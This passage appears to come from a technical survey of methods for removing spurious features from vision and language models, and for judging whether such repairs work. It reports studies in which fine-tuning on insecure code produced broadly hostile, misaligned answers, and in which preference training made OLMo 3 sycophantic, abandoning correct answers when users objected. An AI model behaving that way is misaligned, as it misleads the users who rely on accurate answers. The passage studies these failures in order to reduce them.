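Whether this loss is acceptable depends on what else the representation is used for. A habitat classifier built on the same encoder would need the background, as would a monitor that checks for it. Treating ⟨z, v⟩ as a constant when computing updates protects the encoding, because the penalty then no longer trains the encoder to shrink it. Fel and colleagues varied how much of the gradient through ⟨z, v⟩ reached the encoder and found a sharp threshold. The original direction still detected the background about as well as after ERM below this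 threshold, but failed to detect it above. A larger λ lowered the threshold.

Applying LEACE at block 9 of a trainable DINOv2 produced a third outcome. A nonlinear probe could still detect the background there with an AUC above 0.98, although the original direction had an AUC of only 0.44 and a new linear probe only 0.59.

LEACE makes the average activation the same for both backgrounds, but the way the entries vary together can still differ. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) on water and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) on land, all equally likely. Both averages are (0, 0), so a linear probe can do no better than a constant answer. But |z₁ + z₂| − |z₁ − z₂| is 2 on water and −2 on land, and a single layer of rectified linear units can compute it, since |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u). Later layers can therefore make the background linearly decodable again, which explains why linear probes recovered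 it within two layers. The penalties gave higher WGA than the erasure methods at this block.

### Rules that depend on the image

A penalty can also apply only in some images. Fel and colleagues multiply it by an indicator of context:

E[Σₖ 1(cₖ > 0) ν(z, vₖ)²],

where cₖ is the activity of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) unit that detects the k-th context, and vₖ is the direction of the feature to ignore in that context. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would encourage the reliance, but the text describes a penalty.)

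They trained readouts on a frozen DINOv3, a later version of the network, for classes from a small subset of ImageNet. For the English springer, a dog breed, the rule was to rely on the tongue when it was visible and otherwise on the ears. The attribution maps followed the rule, but masking parts of the image gives better evidence. For golf balls, the rule was to rely on the tee if there was one and otherwise on the ball. In images with a tee, masking the tee lowered the class score by about 27%, and masking the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a readout trained to rely on the ball, masking the ball lowered the score by about 50%, and masking the tee did not lower it.

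The penalty works just as well when its user specifies a wrong rule, whether deliberately or by mistake. One readout, for example, learned to recognise chainsaws by the wood in the picture. Its score fell by about 75% when the wood was masked but barely changed when the saw was masked.

### Chest drains in CheXpert

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on X-rays. Fel and colleagues built a perfectly confounded training set of 1,152 CheXpert patients, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither. They trained a linear readout on a frozen X-ray encoder. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 33.3% with standard empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and 56.0% with training data balanced across the four groups. Penalising the drain direction, which they estimated from labelled images, closed most of the gap between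 these two results.

They then had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, choose the features to penalise:

1. They trained an SAE on the encoder's activations and kept the 120 units that best separated X-rays with and without a pneumothorax.
2. For each unit, the language model saw five X-rays with the active regions highlighted and scored from 0 to 10 how spurious the unit was. One version of the prompt asked about tubes and drains. The other asked about anything that isn't evidence of a pneumothorax and never mentioned drains.
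3. Units that scored at least 8 were used to rank 600 other X-rays. Within each diagnosis, Fel and colleagues paired the X-rays in the top 40% with those in the bottom 40%.
4. They averaged the differences between paired activations to get a first direction, then added the main directions in which these differences varied.

The general prompt led to 38 units. Some responded to drains, and others to electrode leads, printed text or the edges of the image. When the penalties used several directions from either prompt, they matched the 56.0% achieved by balanced training, and in several cases exceeded it. Eight directions worked better than one, even for pairs based on drain labels, perhaps because drains differ in side, position and angle.

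The language model was given no drain labels, but the procedure still depended on them. The 600 X-rays contained equal numbers of all four combinations of diagnosis and drain, and assembling them required knowing who had a drain. If these X-rays had been as confounded as the training set, every patient with a pneumothorax would have had a drain, and ranking within each diagnosis could not have separated the drain from the pneumothorax. Fel and colleagues also chose the number of directions by WGA on validation data, which requires drain labels. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can recognise a spurious unit, but weaker evidence that the whole repair can run without annotation. With only 25 test patients per group, small differences from 56.0% also mean little.

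### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method for language models by Casademunt and colleagues, deletes labelled concept directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model must learn the task without them. A reliance penalty instead leaves the activations intact and discourages the model from using those directions. The analysis by Fel and colleagues suggests that deletion can leave the model's initial reliance in place. If a projection removes a concept direction v while a linear readout trains on fixed activations, the readout's weight along v gets no updates, so the initial reliance on v returns if the projection is switched off after training.

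*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* compares CAFT with other methods on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Fine-tuning such a model to write insecure code also makes it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. According to the paper, this happens because the training examples were generated as if by a malicious programmer, so this persona is perfectly confounded with the task.

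| Method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE units | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Blocking updates along a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| The same, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |

The task is to write insecure code, so a higher figure in the last column is better. Both versions of CAFT reduced misalignment but also lowered task performance somewhat. The last two rows look like another case of re-encoding, because the labelled direction worked for one epoch, then lost most of its effect as the model learned the persona along other directions.

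*CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the concept from a text's representation before it reaches the classifier. It targets shortcuts such as a link between reviews about food and positive sentiment. The method first trains a concept classifier to recognise a review's topic, then trains a *content extractor* to change the representation so that the concept classifier can no longer tell the topics apart. A second network has to reconstruct the original representation from the result, which discourages the extractor from deleting other information too. Without this second network, RoBERTa's accuracy on Yelp restaurant and business reviews fell from 91.5% to 79.8%.

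A further network g then processes both the original representation x and the extracted content x_c. To weaken the shortcut, training minimises

max(0, 1 − cos(g(x), g(x_c)) − M),

and to strengthen it, max(0, cos(g(x), g(x_c)) − M). With M = 0.2, for example, the first loss is zero once the cosine reaches 0.8, and the second is zero once it falls to 0.2. The option to strengthen a shortcut is for users whose future data will have the same correlation.

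On test reviews with balanced topics, CURE raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points for three older language models on film reviews and by about 2 points on Yelp. In principle, M controls the strength of the effect, but accuracy fell unevenly as M increased, so it would be hard to use M to set a chosen level of reliance.

Kocak and colleagues train the concept classifier only once, which creates the same risk as a fixed v. The extractor is trained against that one classifier, and a new one might still detect the topic. They also describe CURE as unsupervised, although GPT-4o supplied a topic label for every review. When people rated ten of these labels per dataset, 100% of the ratings were favourable for Yelp and 70% for the film reviews.

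### Concept-guided fine-tuning of vision transformers

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, return to the older idea of masks, but have other models draw them. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation model finds them in each image. Training then adjusts the classifier's relevance map Φ, which shows how much each patch contributed to the answer, by minimising a weighted sum of

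- −log Φ, averaged over the patches inside the concept mask;
- −log(1 − Φ), averaged over the patches outside it;
- the cross-entropy between the model's output and its own predicted class, which keeps the answers stable.

Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes, although selecting the concepts used 30 images per class. The next table shows the accuracy of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard models misclassify, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

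| Training | ImageNet validation set | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% |
| Masks of the whole object | 80.3% | 24.1% | 41.7% |
| Masks of the concepts | 82.6% | 26.1% | 42.3% |

Most of the gain on the harder datasets came from having a mask at all, and naming the concepts added 0.6 to 2 points. The sizes of these gains are uncertain, because the concept-guided model's accuracy on ImageNet-A is 24.1% in one of the paper's other tables and 27.8% in another. Another experiment suggests that the penalty outside the mask is the important part. Removing it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, while removing the reward for relevance inside the mask left accuracy unchanged. This makes the method closer to that of Ross and colleagues than its name suggests.

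Accuracy also improved on the 500 classes left out of fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, it rose by an average of 8.0 points across four models for these classes, compared with 7.3 points for the classes used in fine-tuning. The models therefore seem to have learned something general about which parts of an image to use. However, the evaluation did not include swapped backgrounds, and better accuracy on hard photographs is only indirect evidence that the models rely less on backgrounds.

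The concepts a language model selects as relevant may also differ from those the user would choose. Elisha and colleagues see an advantage in allowing concepts outside the object, and give water as useful evidence for a duck. On Waterbirds, a mask that included the water would reward the model for using the spurious background.

### Naming or showing the feature

All of these methods need someone or something to identify the feature, whether with a mask, a set of paired images, a topic label or a judgement about SAE units. The easiest features to penalise are therefore those one can add and remove, such as a pasted background or a watermark. It is much harder to make pairs of X-rays that differ only in the hospital's equipment.

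When nobody knows which feature to avoid, Ross and colleagues suggest training one model, recording the inputs it is most sensitive to, and training a second model with a penalty for relying on those inputs. Repeating this gives several accurate models that use different features, and an expert chooses among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second model was as accurate as a model trained on clean digits, but a later one began to use the squares again.

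GRASP, the method that *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes, also needs no label for the feature. It fine-tunes a LoRA adapter in the ordinary way, takes the largest component uvᵀ of each layer's update, and discards the adapter. It then fine-tunes again, replacing each layer's gradient G with

G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ,

so that the model can't learn that component again. (Here u and v are the singular vectors of the update.) On the insecure-code task, misalignment was 0.0% after three epochs and task performance was 92.3%, better than either version of CAFT on both counts.

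GRASP assumes that the shortcut pushes every example's gradient in one shared direction, while the task's contribution is spread over many directions, so the shortcut dominates the largest component. Sun and Troitskii found the opposite in their classifiers, where keeping the largest components reduced reliance on the shortcut. A persona shared by every training example fits GRASP's assumption much better than a feature that appears in only some examples.

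The paper also tested GRASP on financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of it leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.34 to 0.47, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.40. Both methods made the model's financial advice worse, lowering its quality from 1.69 on a five-point scale to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

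If the shortcut is weak or the task is simple, the largest component may correspond to the task itself, and GRASP would then keep the model from learning the task. The paper recommends inspecting the component before removing it, which again requires someone who can recognise a spurious feature.

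## Spurious features in preference training of language models

In the tasks so far, each training example had a correct label. Chatbot developers also train models on preferences, where the label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that such a label doesn't give the reason. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, contain more bold text and lists, or agree more with the user, a model can learn to favour those features over accuracy. Researchers call excessive agreement *sycophancy*.

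### Reward models and preference margins

A *reward model* is a network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Developers usually train it so that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

They then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly, using the reward

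r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before DPO, and β is a constant. The *preference margin* is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the rejected one, and DPO minimises −log σ(margin).

Preference training can amplify a small bias. If training maximises the reward r and penalises departures from the original model with strength β, the best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the reward of answers that agree with the user. This gives them only a 55% chance of being preferred to otherwise equal answers. But with β = 0.1, the odds of an agreeing answer rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, so a model that agreed 20% of the time would now agree 65% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of training strongly amplifies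 a slight preference for longer answers in the data.

### Changing one attribute of an answer

The matched pairs used to test classifiers also work for reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to test five reward models. To measure reliance on length, they had a language model write a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a padded correct answer for each school maths problem in a set. These averaged 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. A reward model that doesn't rely on length should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

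An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on the unpadded answers but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often scored the incorrect answer higher when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the bias toward longer answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

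Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, which lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. To test for sycophancy, they changed the prompt so that the user suggested an answer. They used only questions on which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Prefers the wrong answer when the user suggests it | Prefers the right answer when the user suggests it |
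|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Without a suggestion, every model would score 100% in the last column. DeBERTa scores 60.2%, so a correct suggestion made it prefer a wrong answer in about 40% of cases. Its 63.3% therefore probably reflects general sensitivity to prompt changes as well as sycophancy. AllenAI-Llama-8B gives much clearer evidence of reliance on agreement, because wrong suggestions changed its preference more than half the time and correct ones almost never did.

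### Repairing a reward model

Fein and colleagues then computed a difference of means for each feature, using activations just before the layer that produces the score, and projected it out. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, this reduced the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length from 0.61 to 0.07. Removing the length direction lowered the five models' average accuracy on the test from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that this loss is within an acceptable margin of 5 points, but that margin is as wide as the gap between the first and fifth models on the test's leaderboard, so the small size of the loss is better evidence that the repair is safe than the fact that it falls within the margin.

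The projection didn't work for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other harm. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction for agreement also carries information the reward model needs.

Evidence for other repairs is mostly indirect. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model whose average score hardly varies with answer length. But long and short answers also differ in content, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tests for sycophancy by checking whether answers contain the phrase "Yes, you are right." *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also uses an inserted phrase. A fixed phrase is much easier to detect and remove than agreement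 in general.

Correcting one feature can also change others. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length may push a model towards sycophancy or expressions of confidence. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to stop DPO from increasing the use of bold text, emojis, tables, dashes and horizontal lines. Most methods aimed at one of these usefully reduced the others too, probably because they acted on formatting in general.

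### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO compared

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) tested whether some training methods are more vulnerable to spurious features than others. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains only on the preferred answers, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. They used three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

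They built nine training sets for maths, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints. Each set had one version with a spurious pattern in 10% of the examples and another with it in 90%. In some sets the preferred answers contained an unnecessary word or date, and in others they came from a narrow range, such as only the numbers 1 to 5. They trained 3 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 162 models and tested them on a wider range of examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three model sizes, first at 10% and then at 90%.

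| Task and spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Document, certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Document, a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Document, answer late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
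| Document, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

On the other two instruction tasks, SFT and KTO scored below 1% and DPO at most 13.3%, so these tasks reveal little about robustness.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods are better for maths and SFT is better for questions about documents. The accuracy levels support this, but most of these gaps were already there at 10%, so the change in accuracy from 10% to 90% is more relevant to robustness. By that measure, SFT did worst on documents, losing 35.7 points when most preferred answers were "no answer", while DPO lost no more than 3 points on any task.

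DPO may have been stable only because it changed the models less. SFT ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and DPO for one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The results don't include the models' accuracy before training, which would show how much each method changed them. For the added words and dates, accuracy is a poor measure of reliance, since a model could put a date in every answer and still be right.

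### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

The next spurious feature arose in the real training process of OLMo 3, an open language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used these to test the 7-billion-parameter model after each stage of training. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly at first, and then objected with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the final stage, reinforcement learning.

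The DPO data contain about 260,000 pairs, and hardly any look like a cause of this. Only 4% have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in 11 pairs, but none shows a model wrongly giving in. A language model labelled 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Fel and colleagues also used a language model as a judge. It labelled under 1% of the data sycophantic, with more cases among the rejected answers than the preferred ones.

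Blank and colleagues trace the rise to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, wrote the rejected one. The developers used this method, called *delta learning*, because a model can improve by learning the difference between a stronger model and a weaker one. But every trait that distinguishes the two models is then confounded with the label. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

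We can derive the reward that fits such data best. Let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that the stronger and weaker models write answer y. Given two answers, the odds that the stronger model wrote y₁ and the weaker one y₂, and not the reverse, are

p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) / (p_R(y₁) p_C(y₂)).

The logarithm of these odds is the difference between two rewards of the form ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)). If this reward carries over to conversations in which the user objects, the reward for giving in is about ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the two models' sycophancy rates. For the Qwen pair, this is ln 22.5 ≈ 3.1. The data contain almost no such conversations, so the calculation assumes that the student generalises to them from ordinary answers.

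Several experiments support this explanation:

- With 15 pairs of writers drawn from nine models, ln(s_C/s_R) accounted for 76% of the variance in the students' sycophancy rates.
- Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected answers gave 0.6%.
- SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers matters.
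- Six other methods that learn from good and bad answers, including KTO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did.

The swap is strong evidence that differences between the writers cause the effect, but it is less clear that the relevant difference is their sycophancy rates. Larger models were often more sycophantic, so the log-ratio partly reflects the gap in size or ability between the two writers.

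The rise in sycophancy also depends on the benchmark. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the same OLMo 3 model on three other benchmarks, and DPO raised its scores by only 2.2 to 4.0 points.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer after rebuttals | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
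| Protects the user's self-image | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Across three model families and the same three benchmarks, preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT create most sycophancy. This is consistent with the rise from 12% to 32%, but it means that DPO greatly increased one kind of sycophancy in a model that was already sycophantic in other ways. In their first benchmark, a stronger model writes increasingly persuasive rebuttals, which may explain why the rate was already high after SFT.

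### Why filtering the pairs fails

If a few pairs caused the rise in sycophancy, one could remove them. Blank and colleagues computed the average change in activations between the SFT and DPO models on the test conversations, then looked for pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same direction. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 pairs that scored highest by this method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Fel and colleagues used a better direction and removed 30,000 pairs, which lowered sycophancy slightly.

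Many preference pairs each seem to contribute a little to the increase in sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen delta-learning pairs were enough to produce the full increase, so one could discard more than 70% of the DPO data without reducing sycophancy.

In other datasets, some pairs carry much more of the signal than others. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores each pair by how much more a model favours the preferred answer when instructed to be sycophantic. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can produce sycophancy even though the pairs look unrelated to it. Blank and colleagues reproduced this on an older dataset, Tulu 2.5. But on the delta-learning pairs, the selected subset raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than a random subset did.

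### Inoculation prompting and preventative steering

Two other methods keep the data but reduce the need to learn the unwanted behaviour from it. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that asks for the behaviour, such as "flatter the user", and removes it after training. If the instruction already makes the flattering training answers likely, the model can fit them without becoming much more flattering in general.

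As a simplified example, suppose the original model flatters the user in 20% of its answers and training raises the rate to 80%. Assume also that any change in log-odds that the model learns with the instruction still applies without it.

| Rate with the instruction, before training | Change in log-odds during training | Rate without the instruction, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no effect) | +2.77 | 80% |
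| 60% | +0.98 | 40% |
| 80% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | −0.81 | 10% |

The model still learns some flattery if the instruction is weak, and it becomes less flattering than it was at first if the instruction is too strong.

*Preventative steering* does the same thing inside the network. During training, it changes the activations to z + αv, with α > 0, by adding a multiple of the concept direction, so that the model already shows the behaviour. After training, the developers stop adding the direction.

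Bhalla and colleagues deliberately planted traits in Llama-3.1-8B by altering 5% of the SFT data and 5% of the DPO pairs used to train it. The traits included cheerfulness, overconfidence and a tendency to mention goblins. Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping all substantially reduced these traits. *Reward shaping* subtracts a multiple of a concept score from each answer's reward.

The results were worse for behaviour that arose from unaltered data. DPO on the OLMo 3 pairs made several models comply with harmful requests more often. Inoculation prompting did not consistently help, and steering towards refusal on the preferred answers weakened the refusal direction. Steering on the rejected answers worked better, but reward shaping was the most reliable method. None of the methods reliably reduced sycophancy about physics, which Bhalla and colleagues had traced to a small cluster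 of pairs.

### Penalising reliance in the preference margin

Fel and colleagues applied the reliance penalty from the previous section to OLMo 3, with the preference margin as the score. The penalty discourages the model from using the sycophancy direction to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. The direction comes from other conversations, so the training pairs don't need to contain visible sycophancy.

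In one run, they computed the direction from 4,706 conversations in which the SFT model either gave up a correct answer after an objection or kept it. They trained for one epoch on 124,942 delta-learning pairs, applying the Gradient × Input penalty at layer 17 of 32 and recomputing the direction every 10 steps.

They compared each method with ordinary DPO at lower learning rates. A lower learning rate reduces sycophancy, but only because the model learns less of everything. Data filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting gave roughly the same trade-off as lowering the learning rate. Only Gradient × Input kept sycophancy near its level after SFT while preserving DPO's gains on six benchmarks. Preventative steering was the second-best method.

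Fel and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful methods need visible examples of the behaviour in the data. This makes sense for reward shaping, because subtracting a sycophancy score changes little if the two answers have similar scores. It explains less convincingly why the swap and noise penalties also failed here. For a linear readout, these penalties are zero under the same condition as the Gradient × Input penalty, so the linear theory doesn't predict their different results.

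Gradient × Input also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, using penalty weights between 0.1 and 1. The result for the largest model is less certain because DPO had raised its sycophancy less.

Fel and colleagues tried to locate the change in the 7-billion-parameter model by copying layers from a penalised model into the ordinary DPO model. Copying five consecutive layers ending at or just after the penalised one reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, and average benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the ordinary DPO model's. Copying a single layer reproduced at most 20% of the reduction.

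The test conversations closely resemble those used to compute the direction, so success on them is weak evidence about flattery or agreement with opinions. The sycophancy rate also counts only cases where the model's first answer was right, so a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly. Anyone using the penalty should check that the model still accepts valid corrections.

Changing which models write the answers may be simpler. Blank and colleagues recommend using models with similar sycophancy rates, or having a judge pick answers from a large pool of models. Training only on the OLMo 3 pairs that were made with a judge produced less than half the usual increase in sycophancy.

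### When people prefer the feature

If a reward model's task is to predict which answer people will choose, and people prefer longer or more agreeable answers, then length and agreement are core features. They are spurious only if the task is to identify accurate or useful answers, which preferences measure imperfectly. More labels of the same kind won't solve this problem, because the labels are biased.

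In *From Constitutions to Control*, a language model, Gemma, chose between answers guided by a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because this reward model scores named behaviours separately, its developers could penalise sycophancy directly. A stronger penalty made the scores depend less on whether users said they liked or disliked the content. Setting the penalty means deciding how far to overrule the recorded preferences.

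Features that are usually considered undesirable, such as length and agreement, can be useful in some answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two methods of removing length bias that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. In the OLMo 3 data, when exactly one answer endorsed a true premise, that answer was preferred 87.3% of the time. The undesirable feature is agreement regardless of the truth, which is much harder to isolate than agreement itself.

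The word "spurious" fits the rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy better. In the delta-learning pairs, the larger model's answer was automatically labeled as preferred, so nobody had chosen an answer for being agreeable. The developers wanted OLMo 3 to gain the larger model's ability, but it also picked up the larger model's tendency to give in.

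## Judging whether a repair has worked

A repair can pass one test and fail another. A MARLA correction can reach a high worst-group accuracy (WGA) by reversing the model's use of the background. The sycophancy penalty did well on conversations that closely resembled those used to design it. Anyone deciding whether to accept a repaired model therefore needs several checks, and should set the pass criterion for each before seeing any results.

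### The checks

| Check, before and after the repair | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy on fresh data | General damage to the model |
| Accuracy of every group on fresh data | Exceptions that the model still gets wrong |
| Change the spurious feature in matched pairs | Reliance that accuracy hides, including reversed reliance |
| Repeat this with values of the feature that the repair never used | A repair that works only for familiar backgrounds |
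| Change the core feature and keep the spurious one | Loss of core information |
| Change the other known shortcuts | Errors that the old shortcut had been preventing |
| Train new probes for the spurious feature | Mistaking a feature that the model still encodes for one it has lost |
| Repeat the repair with several random seeds | A lucky training run |

Fresh data are examples that played no part in training, in estimating a concept direction or in choosing settings.

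For matched pairs, the flip rate is especially likely to miss reliance when several shortcuts support the same answer. Alavi (*Peel, Don't Whack*, 2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a tint and a border. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the answer, because the others still supported the original answer. A test based on flips found nothing in three of five training runs, while a test based on scores found all eight shortcuts.

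Testing a repair on unfamiliar values of the spurious feature matters because a model can learn a shortcut that extends beyond its training examples. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that ImageNet classifiers treat a Chinese watermark as evidence for a carton, even when its text differs from the watermarks in the training images. A repair that used only the original text might leave the model relying on watermarks with other text.

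A repair can weaken a model's reliance on the core feature, so that reliance needs its own check. Some repairs train on edited images, and the editing may accidentally change the bird but keep the old label. Alavi simulated this error in a model repaired with new backgrounds. When 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class, WGA fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. In a test that swapped the birds, the share of images that the model classified by the bird fell from 90% to 18%.

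Results can also vary widely between seeds. When Gourabathina and colleagues selected models using only race labels on CheXpert, JTT had an average worst-group accuracy of 58.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the standard error of that average is about 9 points. Some methods for fitting a readout ignore the seed and give the same answer every time, so a spread of zero isn't always evidence that a result is reliable.

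### How many examples a group needs

If a group has n independent test examples and the model's true accuracy on it is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Fel and colleagues' CheXpert test set had 25 patients per group, so their 56.0% for balanced training corresponds to about 14 right answers in 25. The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44/25), or 9.9 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for a single result of 14 in 25 runs from 37% to 73%.

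The formula breaks down near 0% and 100% (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). If a model gets all 25 examples right, the estimated standard error is zero, but an exact 95% interval extends down to 86%.

The next table shows roughly how many examples a group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. For separate test sets, the number is

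7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. If both models classify the same examples, the bracket becomes D − (p₂ − p₁)², where D is the share of examples that exactly one model gets right. The last column assumes that the repair spoils 5% of all answers and corrects enough others to produce the stated gain.

| True improvement | Separate test sets, examples in each | Same examples for both models |
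|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8,100 | 2,350 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 460 |
| 10 points | 290 | 150 |
| 20 points | 60 | 50 |

Testing both models on the same examples requires far fewer examples than testing them on separate sets, but 25 per group is still too few to detect even a 20-point improvement. Two pictures of the same bird are not independent examples, so the relevant sample size is the number of different birds.

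### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Measured WGA also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy numbers. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of four groups, with 25 test examples per group. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 9.2 points, so at least one group will usually score below 70% by chance. The expected minimum of four independent normal variables is 1.03 standard deviations below their mean, so the expected WGA is about 70 − 1.03 × 9.2, or 61%. With eight groups, the 1.03 rises to 1.42.

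Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, encountered this bias when testing *prediction sets*, which are sets of possible labels, built here to contain the right one for 90% of the images in each group. On Waterbirds, the rate in the worst group averaged 86.6%, below the target. But when they simulated a method that met the target in every group, with equally few examples, the worst group still averaged only 87.0%.

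The bias is largest when accuracy is about equal across groups, which is the goal of a good repair. If the true accuracies were 40%, 90%, 90% and 90% before a repair and 70% in every group afterwards, the true WGA would rise by 30 points. With 25 examples per group, the measured WGA would rise by 21 points on average, from about 40% to 61%. One way to avoid this bias is to choose the group of interest in advance, such as waterbirds on land, and compare its accuracy before and after the repair on fresh data.

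The measured gap between the best and worst groups tends to be too large. In the example with four equal groups, it would average about 19 points although the true gap is zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that bootstrapping, which recalculates the gap on random resamples of the test data, doesn't solve this, because resampling adds more noise to an estimate that is already too high. They instead estimate the variance between groups, subtract the part due to sampling, and apply a second correction for the bootstrap. On a dataset of people's incomes, the usual measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

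### Several shortcuts at once

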